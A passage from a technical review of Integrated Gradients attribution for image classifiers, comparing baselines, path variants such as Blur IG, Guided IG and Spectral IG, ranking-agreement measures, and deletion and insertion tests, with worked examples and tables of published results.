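Xu and colleagues use a photograph of a starfish to show the harm noise can do. IG with a random baseline highlighted spots away from the starfish, while the Blur IG map followed its shape. They attribute the stray spots to new extrema on the path. However, a random baseline also puts noise into the difference factor, which would speckle the map even if the network did not respond to the new extrema, so the example cannot separate the two causes.

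They also examined what the network predicts along the path from baseline to image. For 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong class the network predicted before the correct one. They reasoned that a natural path should produce a wrong class that a person would find plausible.

For lemons, the most frequent wrong class was "jackfruit" on the IG path and "ping-pong ball" on the Blur IG path. For juncos, which are small birds, it was "stingray" on the IG path. To measure how plausible the wrong classes were, Xu and colleagues counted the steps between the wrong class and the right one in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which related classes lie close together. The average was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline.

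The difference is about half a step. Xu and colleagues tested whether it exceeded a quarter of a step and obtained a t value of 1.674, just above the threshold of 1.660. Distance in the tree also reflects similarity in meaning, which is a poor guide to visual similarity. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in the tree than a ping-pong ball is, although a blurred lemon looks more like the ball.

A guarantee about pixel brightness does not extend to the network's predictions. Blurring the lemon adds no bright or dark spots, but it removes the texture that distinguishes a lemon from a smooth ball. The network then detects a different object, which is the problem Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

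### Starting images that already belong to a class

The network can also favour a class when given the first image on the path, as Picard and colleagues found with plain replacement images. In their main text, they describe the network as confident for most of these images, but in the appendix, which covers eight of them, they describe it as confident for only "some".

This matters for IG even when the class under study has a score near zero at the baseline. Let z_c be the logit of class c and p_c its probability. The gradient of the probability is

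∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The sum runs over all classes. If the network gives the baseline a 90% probability of being a maze, the "maze" logit dominates the sum at the start of the path. A pixel can then gain attribution for "goldfinch" by making the image look less like a maze, even if that pixel has nothing to do with birds. Explaining the logit z_c instead removes the other classes from the formula, but the gradients still come from images that the network classifies as mazes.

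Picard and colleagues studied the usual replacement images for use in removal tests, and also found that those that erased more information from a photograph pushed it further from the training data. As an alternative, they optimised an image until the inputs to the network's last layer were close to zero. The resulting image varied greatly across nine networks, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

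Tan instead defines an uninformative baseline by the network's predictions. The maximum-entropy baseline is the image that maximises the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is largest when every class has the same probability (0.001 each for 1,000 classes). Gradient ascent finds this image, which can be reused for every photograph given to that network. Tan tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it matched or beat most other baselines, although Gaussian noise did slightly better on a ResNet18 network. The test favours the new baseline because it replaces deleted pixels with values from the maximum-entropy image and then measures entropy. Equal probabilities also don't prove that an image is empty, since evidence for different classes can balance out. *FRInGe* keeps Tan's criterion but sets no baseline image in advance. It changes the photograph step by step to bring the predictions closer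 to equal probabilities, though it may stop before reaching them.

### Strong gradients that do not cancel

The late part of the path adds little to the total score, but it can still change how the total is divided among the pixels. Suppose the output over the second half of a path is 0.9 + 5(x₁ − x₂), and both pixels brighten together from 0.5 to 1. The output stays at 0.9, but this half adds 2.5 to the first pixel's score and subtracts 2.5 from the second's. A map of absolute values would show both pixels as important.

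*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports saturation in Inception-v3 and compares maps from the unsaturated and saturated parts of the path. The map from the saturated part was much noisier, and the full IG map looked more like it than like the map from the unsaturated part. The early steps can therefore contribute most of the total score while the late steps contribute much of the visible pattern.

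*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) explains where the strong late gradients come from. The path is a single line through a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Even where the class score is flat along this line, images very close to it can have much higher or lower scores, so the gradient can still be large. In the paper's measurements, the gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path, so most of it reflects changes in directions the path doesn't take.

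The paper found that gradients at different positions on the path tend to be similar, so averaging cancels less of their sideways noise than it would if they were independent. Averaging 500 independent gradients would reduce the noise to about 4% of its size at one step. But if the noise at any two steps has a correlation of ρ, averaging cannot reduce it below √ρ of its original size. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 32% of the noise, however many steps the program uses. Irrelevant pixels can therefore get high scores that are not numerical errors and that more steps would not remove.

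Guided IG avoids some of these gradients by changing the order in which pixels appear. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values. Pixels with steep gradients keep their current values until the surroundings have changed. With a black baseline for both methods, the Guided IG map for a photograph of a house finch had much less noise outside the bird than the IG map.

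Guided IG's map is clean partly because the method aims to keep the absolute contributions along the path small, so it would tend to give a less noisy map even if the removed scores reflected the network's behaviour. The baseline's blind spot remains, because a pixel that already equals its baseline value never changes. Each step also depends on the gradients at the previous one, so the steps for one photograph must run in sequence.

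### Coarse structure before fine detail

A newer approach changes the order in which patterns, rather than individual pixels, appear along the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* traces much of the grain in IG maps to the straight path, which introduces coarse shapes, fine texture and noise at the same rate. Networks can respond erratically to faint texture, and IG adds up those responses from the first step.

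The method treats each colour channel of x − x′ as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The strongest patterns usually contain the broad shapes, and the weakest contain fine texture and noise. The spectral path adds the patterns gradually, starting with the strongest and introducing weaker ones later. With the paper's settings, each pattern takes 40% of the path to reach full strength. If each took the whole path, the result would be ordinary IG.

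In an example with a water tower, IG accumulated noisy gradients along the entire path. Blur IG gave scores mainly to the tower's outline. On the spectral path, the gradients stayed weak until the coarse patterns formed a recognisable shape, and the final map was cleaner. According to the paper, ordering patterns by strength does not guarantee a faithful explanation. A network that identifies a Maltese dog by its fine fur, for example, may need the patterns that appear last.

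The spectral path still starts from a black image, but it can give black pixels a nonzero score. In a 2 by 2 image with three white pixels and one black one, the strongest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of 0.45, and the second pattern brings it back to 0. If the network's gradient differs between the brightening and the darkening, the two contributions don't cancel. The path can also leave the valid range, since the white pixel diagonally opposite reaches 1.17, which is brighter than white.

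Changing the path or the baseline does not completely remove the grain, because the gradients still vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Even *FRInGe*, which uses no fixed baseline image, needed smoothing terms to suppress speckle in the images along its path.

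## How the baseline changes which pixels rank highest

A row of seven pixels is enough to show how far a ranking can move when only the baseline changes. A dark object three pixels wide lies on a bright background:

x = (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9)

The model is linear, so it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights are

w = (0.2, 0.2, −1, −2, −1, 0.2, 0.2)

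This model detects dark objects. Its output rises when the middle three pixels are dark and, less strongly, when the outer four are bright. For this input the output is 0.72. Brightening the centre pixel to 0.9 would lower the output by 1.8, and blackening an outer pixel would lower it by 0.18.

In a linear model the gradient factor is the weight itself, whatever the baseline, so every difference between the rankings comes from the difference factor. The four baselines are:

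- Black: 0 everywhere.
- Blurred: the mean of each pixel and its two neighbours, with the border pixels repeated, which gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9).
- Uniform: one random draw, (0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7).
- Gaussian: the input plus the noise (0.05, −0.2, 0.1, 0.02, 0.3, −0.1, 0.05).

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Black | Blurred | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
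| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 (centre) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sum of scores | | | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Output at the baseline | | | 0 | 0 | −1.28 | 0.24 |
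| Top three | | | Any three of 1, 2, 6, 7 | 3 and 5, then 2 or 6 | 5, 3, 4 | 5, 3, then 2 or 4 |

Completeness holds in every column, since the scores in each sum to 0.72 minus the output at the baseline. The model outputs 0 at both the black and blurred baselines, so the scores for each sum to 0.72. The black baseline assigns all of this to the background, while the blurred baseline assigns 0.60 to the two ends of the object.

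The centre pixel has the largest weight, yet it does not rank first in any column. It scores 0 from the black baseline because it is black, and 0 from the blurred baseline because its neighbours are equally dark. These two scores would be 0 on every run. Its scores from the two noise baselines are low only because the random values happened to be close to 0. The centre pixel would rank first in about two thirds of uniform draws, and its average score over all such draws is 1, twice that of pixels 3 and 5. A white baseline would also rank it first, with a score of 2.

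### When the gradient factor changes the order

Making the output nonlinear does not by itself change these rankings. Suppose the model passes its weighted sum s through an increasing function g, such as the S-shaped curve that turns a logit into a probability. If s′ is the weighted sum at the baseline, the score becomes

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (g(s) − g(s′))/(s − s′)

The fraction is positive and the same for every pixel, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. The gradient factor can reorder pixels only if the network combines several units that respond differently along the path, as image networks do.

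Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this effect with functions of two pixels. Each function peaks at 1 when both pixels have the value 127, on a scale from 0 to 255. They assigned random values between 0 and 0.5 to the other points of a 20 by 20 grid, then interpolated smoothly between the points. A small change in either pixel lowers the output sharply, so both matter equally at the peak. For some of these functions, IG still gave one of the two pixels a score of zero.

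With a black baseline, both pixels would have the same difference factor, 127, so any gap between their scores would come from the slopes along the path to the peak. Another baseline would change the path and its slopes, which could reverse the ranking of the two pixels.

### Published maps side by side

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* offers the broadest visual comparison on photographs. It uses four ImageNet images that Inception V4 classifies correctly with high confidence, including the goldfinch and the killer whale. Its figures change one thing at a time:

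- **IG maps beside the photographs.** The green background of the goldfinch ranks high and the black skin of the whale ranks low.
- **A baseline colour of the reader's choice.** The chosen colour falls to the bottom of the ranking.
- **Maximum-distance, blurred, uniform and Gaussian baselines.** Sliders set σ for the blurred and Gaussian baselines. By the IG formula, widening the blur lets pixels deeper inside a smooth object move up.
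- **One noise image against many.** A button switches from a single draw to 500 samples. Pixels that ranked high or low only because of one draw then lose their places.
- **Black against the training set.** The last figure places the black-baseline map beside expected gradients with training photographs as baselines.

The article finds the maps from the blurred and Gaussian-noise baselines reasonable, along with those that use training photographs as baselines. It warns against relying on this impression because four images are too few and because viewers favor maps that outline the object they expect the network to use.

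The article illustrates the danger with an altered version of MNIST, in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. A network used the corner to reach more than 99% accuracy. A smoothed edge detector outlined the digit and looked like a good explanation, although its output does not depend on the network at all. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner. A viewer who chose a baseline by how well its map traces the digit would choose wrongly here.

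Margeloiu and colleagues compare uniform and Gaussian baselines (σ = 1) on the same skin lesions. For each baseline, they show maps from an ordinary network and from several networks trained to resist misleading image changes. With both baselines, the resistant networks had most of their high scores inside the lesion. The choice between the two therefore did not affect the paper's main conclusion, though this too was judged by looking at the maps.

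A mask shows a ranking more directly than a map does. Kapishnikov and colleagues kept the top 20% of the area of a photograph of two Norfolk terriers and hid the rest. Every method's mask shows the same number of pixels, so differences in brightness scale cannot make one method look stronger than another. IG produced grainy masks with each of its baselines. For an edge detector, included for comparison, more of the 20% fell on the background than on the dogs.

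A mask of the top 20% of pixels does not show their order, and it can hide large changes in rank among the pixels below them. In the paper's beetle photograph, using a white baseline as well as the black one raised the dark centre of the insect from the bottom of the ranking. Whether these pixels would enter a 20% mask depends on how many bright pixels still outrank them.

Tan compares the attribution maps from eleven baselines: zero, black, white, the average of the current image, maximum distance, the training average, blurred, uniform, Gaussian and two maximum-entropy images. Pixel rankings can change most between the black and white baselines. If the image is a white digit on a black background, only the strokes can have nonzero scores with a black baseline, while with a white baseline the fully white parts of the strokes score 0 and the background can rank higher.

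### How plotting changes the visible ranking

To plot the scores, Sundararajan and colleagues combine each pixel's three colour scores into one, then scale the pixels of the original photograph by the result. A black pixel therefore stays black however high its score. The black centre of the seven-pixel object would be invisible even with a white baseline, which gives it the highest score.

Most of the maps described above show scores without the photograph, but the way of combining the channels still matters. Three invented pixels illustrate this:

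| Pixel | Red, green and blue scores | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.4, −0.1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rule ranks a different pixel first. The rule in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ranks C first, while the one that Margeloiu and colleagues use ranks A first, so maps from the two papers are hard to compare even when they use the same baseline.

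The baseline affects how much a pixel's three channel scores cancel. With a black baseline, no difference factor is negative, so the scores can have opposite signs only if the gradient factors do. With a noise baseline, the difference factors also have mixed signs, so more of the cancelling is due to chance.

Taking absolute values also moves pixels that count against a class to the top of the ranking. Kapishnikov and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat and a dog, scored for "cat". The scores add up to a positive number in the box around the cat and a negative number in the box around the dog. They explain that if adding the dog lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6, its region must account for −0.4. In a map of absolute values, the dog would also appear bright, and a reader could mistake it for evidence of a cat. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate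 channels.

Both *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and Margeloiu and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, about 894 pixels lie above the cap and appear equally bright, which hides their order. The other pixels keep their order but appear brighter. If the highest score is 1 and the 99th percentile is 0.1, a pixel with a score of 0.05 appears at 50% brightness instead of 5%.

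Rescaling each map separately can make a pixel appear to lose importance when its score has barely changed. In the seven-pixel example, pixel 6 scores 0.18 from black and 0.14 from uniform noise. When each map is scaled to its highest score, pixel 6 drops from full brightness to 16%, because pixel 5 scores 0.90 from uniform noise. Sundararajan and Taly print the sum of the raw scores below each picture to restore some of the information that scaling removes.

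### Measuring how much a ranking changes

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses two measures to compare attribution maps of a photograph before and after a small change. The same measures can compare maps made with two different baselines.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that two maps have in common. For two random rankings of n pixels, the expected overlap is k/n, or about 2% for k = 1,000 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The measure does not depend on the order of pixels within the top k or below it.

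Spearman correlation uses the whole ranking. A program replaces each score with its rank, gives tied pixels their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. For the seven-pixel example, the two measures give:

| Baselines | Pixels shared by the top threes | Spearman correlation |
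|---|---|---|
| Black and blurred | 0 or 1 | −0.46 |
| Black and uniform | 0 | −0.87 |
| Black and Gaussian | 0 or 1 | −0.81 |
| Blurred and uniform | 2 | 0.57 |
| Blurred and Gaussian | 2 or 3 | 0.82 |
| Uniform and Gaussian | 2 or 3 | 0.71 |

Where the table lists two values, the overlap depends on how the program breaks ties. Programs often break ties by position in the image, which would arbitrarily favour pixels near the top left.

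The black baseline ranks pixels in nearly the opposite order from the noise baselines because the object is black and has the largest weights. An object as bright as its background would not produce this reversal. These values come from one deliberately unfavourable case, so they do not predict the correlation for an average photograph.

Noise lowers both measures even when the network and the baseline type stay the same. A second uniform draw, (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1), ranks the centre pixel first, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.61 with that of the first draw. The correlation between blurred and uniform is hardly lower, at 0.57, so it is little evidence that the two types differ. A fair comparison would first measure the correlation between two draws of the same noise type.

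*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proves that, among processes whose ranks do not tend to oppose each other, random noise gives the lowest expected Spearman correlation. A low correlation between two baselines' maps can therefore mean that they highlight different parts of the image, or just that one of them is noisy.

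Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 intensity levels in 512 ImageNet photographs, which SqueezeNet continued to classify in the same way. For IG and for two other methods, the attribution maps from before and after this change shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels, but their overall shape hardly changed. Maps from two baselines may therefore highlight the same object even if only 30% of their top pixels overlap.

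They also measured how far a map's centre of mass moved, and found that this distance matched people's impression of change better than the other two measures did. But when comparing baselines, the distance can be zero even if the maps highlight different pixels. The black and blurred maps of the seven-pixel row are both symmetrical, so both have their centre of mass at pixel 4, although one highlights the background and the other highlights the ends of the object.

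### Shared zeros

Pixels that score zero in both maps can inflate a Spearman correlation, as in the MNIST comparison by Sundararajan and Taly of trained and randomized networks. The size of the effect follows from the ranks. Let z be the share of pixels with a score of zero in both maps, and let the other scores be positive and unrelated. In both maps the zeros occupy the bottom of the ranking, and their average rank lies half the length of the list below that of the other pixels. For a large image, this gap alone gives a correlation of

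ρ = 3z/(3z + (1 − z)²)

| Share of zeros in both maps | Correlation from the zeros alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

The 50% row agrees with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found by simulation, and the 80% row is close to the case of a typical MNIST digit. Two black-baseline maps of such a digit can therefore correlate almost perfectly even if their attributions differ on every stroke.

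The effect depends on taking absolute values. With signed scores, the zeros lie between the negative and positive scores, near the middle of the ranking, where they add nothing to the correlation if positive and negative scores are equally common. This explains why the correlation in the MNIST comparison fell to 0 when the signs were restored.

Two maps made with different baselines both score a pixel zero only if both baselines match that pixel. Black and blurred baselines both match the image throughout the interior of a black object and across most of an MNIST background. In the seven-pixel row, only the centre pixel scores zero in both maps. Leaving it out lowers the correlation between the maps from −0.46 to −0.87, so including that one pixel obscured much of their disagreement.

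When comparing networks, Sundararajan and Taly keep only the pixels that differ from the baseline. Applying this rule separately to each of two baselines would discard too much. If a black object scores zero with a black baseline and high with a white one, the comparison should detect that change. Leaving out only the pixels that score zero in both maps is better, as is reporting how many there were, since the network may use some of them.

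### What studies have measured

No published study appears to report the top-k overlap or Spearman correlation between IG maps from these four baselines on the same natural photographs, but several measure something similar.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies IG to the feature maps inside a network to score how much a concept contributes to a prediction. It compares a zero baseline with an average feature map and Gaussian noise. The Spearman correlations were high for both alternatives, though the noise baseline deviated more, especially in the deepest layers. These correlations compare how images rank by concept score, not how pixels rank. Each concept score combines many positions, which can cancel the speckle that would disturb a pixel ranking.

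To find the best constant baseline on MNIST, Tan tried values across the whole intensity range for 100 digits per network and recorded which value gave the map with the highest Spearman correlation to a reference map. The best values clustered near the value that made the network's predictions most uncertain, and for two of the four networks they were not near zero. The reference map was a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including IG, so agreement with it does not show that a ranking is correct.

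Myana and colleagues measured how well the highest scores overlap the object in their variant of IG, which has no difference factor. Replacing the zero baseline with an image of ones, a random colour or the average colour barely changed this overlap, which stayed between 0.121 and 0.132 on EVA-02 and between 0.156 and 0.162 on ResNet101. In ordinary IG, the same replacements change which colour scores zero. The comparison suggests that the difference factor causes much of the reordering of pixels when one constant colour replaces another, although two maps can overlap an object equally well and still highlight different parts of it.

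The images along the path can matter too. When Myana and colleagues made a baseline by shuffling the photograph's own pixels, the overlap on EVA-02 fell from 0.132 to 0.052. There was no difference factor, so the drop must come from the network's response to the images along the path. On ResNet101 the overlap rose slightly, from 0.162 to 0.164.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well ordinary IG scores separate objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random object pixel outranks a random background pixel. It was 0.710 with a black baseline, 0.709 with four random baselines and 0.729 with black and white combined. These averages are close even though the beetle's map changed completely. Changing the baseline can raise the ranking of a dark object in one photograph and lower that of a bright object in another, and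 these changes can cancel out in an average over many photographs.

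## What removal tests say about the four baselines

Removal tests replace pixels in order of their scores and record how the network's output changes. If the highest-scoring pixels matter to the network, replacing them should lower the class score quickly. Unlike measures of how well a map overlaps an object, these tests don't assume that the network relies on the object.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

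The deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute an attribution map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Choose a replacement image, such as a flat grey or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Swap the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 1%, for the pixels at the same positions in the replacement image, and run the network on the result.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the photograph remains.
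5. Plot the class score against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better. If the class score falls in a straight line from its full value to 0 over the whole test, the area is 0.5. If it falls in a straight line to 0 over the first 10% of pixels and stays there, the area is 0.05.

The insertion test instead starts from the replacement image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. Both tests need a random ranking as a control, because replacing any large group of pixels damages a photograph.

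Pixels should be sorted by their signed scores, because a pixel with a large absolute score can count against the class, and replacing it may then raise the output.

Many papers also call the replacement image a "baseline", although IG uses its baseline to produce the map and the test uses the replacement image to evaluate that map.

### Comparisons from 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Kapishnikov and colleagues ran an insertion test on ImageNet photographs, starting from a blurred copy of each. They plotted the results against the compressed file size of the partly restored image instead of the share of pixels restored. A few pixels along an edge can reveal more than the same number in a patch of fur, and file size roughly accounts for this. They measured the class probability, as a share of its original value, and the network's accuracy. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is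 better.

| Ranking | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

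Black was the weakest IG baseline on both networks. On ResNet50, it had a lower accuracy score than the edge detector, which finds edges without using the network. The four random baselines clearly beat the black and white pair on ResNet50, but scored nearly the same as the pair on Inception. Some of their gain over black may come from averaging, since four baselines require four paths and four times the computation.

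In the same paper's localization results, however, black and four random baselines nearly tied, both with an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the object) of 0.674. The random baselines therefore gave high scores to pixels that did more to restore the prediction, but did not place more of those scores on the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that their insertion test can replace a localization test when a dataset has no object outlines. This works for comparing their region-based method with IG, where the differences are large, but not for comparing IG baselines.

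A year later, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reported deletion tests on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. The blurred baseline had σ = 20, the Gaussian baseline had σ = 1, and every method used 500 samples. The tests replaced pixels either with a mean value or with the matching pixels from a copy blurred at σ = 20. Uniform noise and training photographs gave better results than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test used blurred pixels as replacements.

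Deleting one pixel removes little information if the pixels around it have almost the same value. A second test in the article therefore deleted a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed similarly on this test, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The article suggests this is because objects usually sit near the middle of a photograph, where the centre of mass of random noise also lies.

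Using 500 samples for every method does not make the comparison fair, because averages over noise baselines converge more slowly. At 500 samples, the noise maps may still contain sampling error, and more samples might have improved their results.

Tan used much smaller networks in 2022: a fully connected network and a convolutional one for MNIST, and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. Tan replaced positively scored pixels with those of the maximum-entropy image and measured how uncertain the network became, using all 10,000 MNIST test digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

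| Baseline | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Uniform | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random map, no IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

Uniform noise came last of the four usual baselines on both MNIST networks but was nearly level with the best on CIFAR-10. The variances in Tan's tables imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each CIFAR-10 average, so the gap of about 0.07 between the noise baselines and the other two is unlikely to be chance. The gap between uniform and Gaussian noise could be. The random map scored 0.322 on CIFAR-10, only 0.06 less than black, so much of every CIFAR-10 score comes from damaging the image in any way.

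### Results from 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* combines the two tests into one score:

DiffID = area under the insertion curve − area under the deletion curve

A higher DiffID is better. On ImageNet with ResNet18, IG from a zero baseline had an insertion area of 0.256 and a deletion area of 0.097, so its DiffID, the difference between the two, was 0.159.

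A separate test in the paper, with 500 ImageNet photographs and the same network, varied the baseline for ordinary IG, Guided IG, and Spectral IG, which adds coarse patterns before fine ones.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

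Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred copy nearly doubled IG's score. According to the paper, IG is sensitive to the baseline because it uses a straight path, on which everything depends on the difference between baseline and input. The best baseline also changed with the path. It was the blurred copy for IG, the mean colour for Guided IG and zero for Spectral IG. The comparison included neither noise baseline. The paper calls its zero baseline a black image, although the two can differ.

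Most of Blur IG's advantage over IG from zero may come from the starting image instead of the blur path. In the paper's main results for ResNet18 on ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.312 and IG from zero scored 0.159, but IG from a blurred baseline reached 0.304 in the baseline test. The 0.312 and 0.304 scores come from separate tests, and a direct comparison would need the same photographs and blur width.

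The choice of output can matter about as much as the baseline. In the paper, explaining logits instead of probabilities with Spectral IG lowered DiffID by an average of 0.129 across three datasets and three networks. A comparison of baselines therefore needs to keep the output fixed.

In 2026, Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines, including both kinds of noise, with their own method, Entropy-Regularized IG. This method omits the difference factor, so the results do not show how ordinary IG would perform.

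The table shows four of the twelve baselines. The accuracy test restores pixels to a blurred image, as Kapishnikov and colleagues did. The Gaussian baseline here is noise centred on zero, not noise added to the photograph. Higher scores are better for insertion and accuracy, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Network and baseline | Insertion | Accuracy | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, zero | 0.591 | 0.891 | 0.537 |
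| EVA-02, blurred | 0.580 | 0.911 | 0.564 |
| EVA-02, uniform | 0.618 | 0.902 | 0.549 |
| EVA-02, Gaussian | 0.612 | 0.904 | 0.558 |
| ResNet101, zero | 0.489 | 0.661 | 0.327 |
| ResNet101, blurred | 0.478 | 0.672 | 0.337 |
| ResNet101, uniform | 0.455 | 0.663 | 0.329 |
| ResNet101, Gaussian | 0.457 | 0.655 | 0.330 |

Uniform noise had the best insertion score of all twelve baselines on EVA-02, 4.5% above zero, but on ResNet101 it scored 7% below zero. Among the four baselines in the table, blur ranked first on accuracy and last on deletion for both networks.

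Four of the other eight baselines were constant: all ones, a random colour, the mean colour and the median colour. These stayed close to zero on most measures. The rest shuffled or scrambled the photograph. Shuffling it in windows gave the best accuracy score on EVA-02 (0.913) and by far the worst deletion score (0.659).

### Why a baseline can win its own test

Removal tests need a replacement image, and IG needs a baseline, because a network cannot process an image with missing pixels. A map may therefore score higher on a test because its baseline represents missing pixels in the same way as the test's replacement image.

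In a linear model, this happens exactly. Suppose the test replaces pixel i, which has weight wᵢ, with the value rᵢ. The output then falls by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

This is also the IG score of pixel i with baseline r. Sorting pixels by that score puts the largest drops first, so no other ranking can do better when r is the replacement image.

The row of seven pixels from the previous section shows the effect. Its output is 0.72, and its three dark middle pixels have the largest weights. The table gives the output after replacing the two pixels that score highest in each map. The table's first row gives a range because some pixels have tied scores.

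| Baseline of the map | Replace with black | Replace with blur | Replace with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.36 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Blurred | 0.72 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| White | 0.72 | 0.42 | −2.28 |

In each column, the map whose baseline matches the replacement image gives the lowest output. When the replacement is black, the black-baseline map does so by selecting two background pixels. Replacing the three pixels with the largest weights has no effect in this test because they are already black.

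Picard and colleagues proved that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on what value replaces the deleted pixels. If that value is zero, the optimal methods for deletion are input times gradient, IG, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn, and RISE averages the network's outputs over many randomly masked copies. With zero as the missing value, all four rank pixels by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its value.

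In their second proposition, which covers uniform noise, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the pixel instead of replacing it. This changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the pixel's value no longer matters, only its weight. Since the noise always brightens a pixel, the output falls fastest if the test starts with the most negative weights.

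If a test instead replaces a pixel with a uniform random value, the average drop is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), which is the score from averaging IG over uniform-noise baselines. Two tests that both use uniform noise can therefore favour different methods. Picard and colleagues also show that the same methods are optimal for insertion.

The blurred baseline's success in the 2020 deletion test now looks less impressive. It did best when the test also replaced pixels by blurring, with the same σ of 20. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether the uniform baseline would do better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but left the question for future work.

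Replacing pixels with a mean value is not neutral either. In a linear model, averaging IG over baselines drawn from the training photographs gives the same scores as a single baseline equal to the average training image. Averaging over uniform-noise baselines gives the same scores as a mid-grey baseline, which is close to the average colour of most photographs. The two baselines that did well in the mean-replacement test are therefore closer to the replacement value than black is. This may explain part of their lead, though the equivalence is exact only in linear models.

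In deep networks, the effect of the replacement is harder to predict, so Picard and colleagues measured it. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing pixels with noise, constant values, local averages, shuffled pixels, or images that kept only part of the frequency content. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement, and results were similarly unstable on a vision transformer. They warn that a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

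However, a baseline does not always do well when it matches the replacement used in the test. Haug and colleagues tested baselines on five collections of tabular data, replacing the highest-scoring inputs with random noise. The uniform baseline often did little or no better than a random ranking, while constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did well. They suggest that uniform draws approximate real table columns poorly, because values in those columns are rarely spread evenly. Their models had only one hidden layer, so the result may not carry over to image networks.

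A fairer design would test every baseline with every replacement and give less weight to pairs in which the two match. A baseline that does well across the other replacements would have stronger support than one that does well only with its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends this comparison, with several values of σ and different numbers of samples.

### The dispute over unfamiliar images

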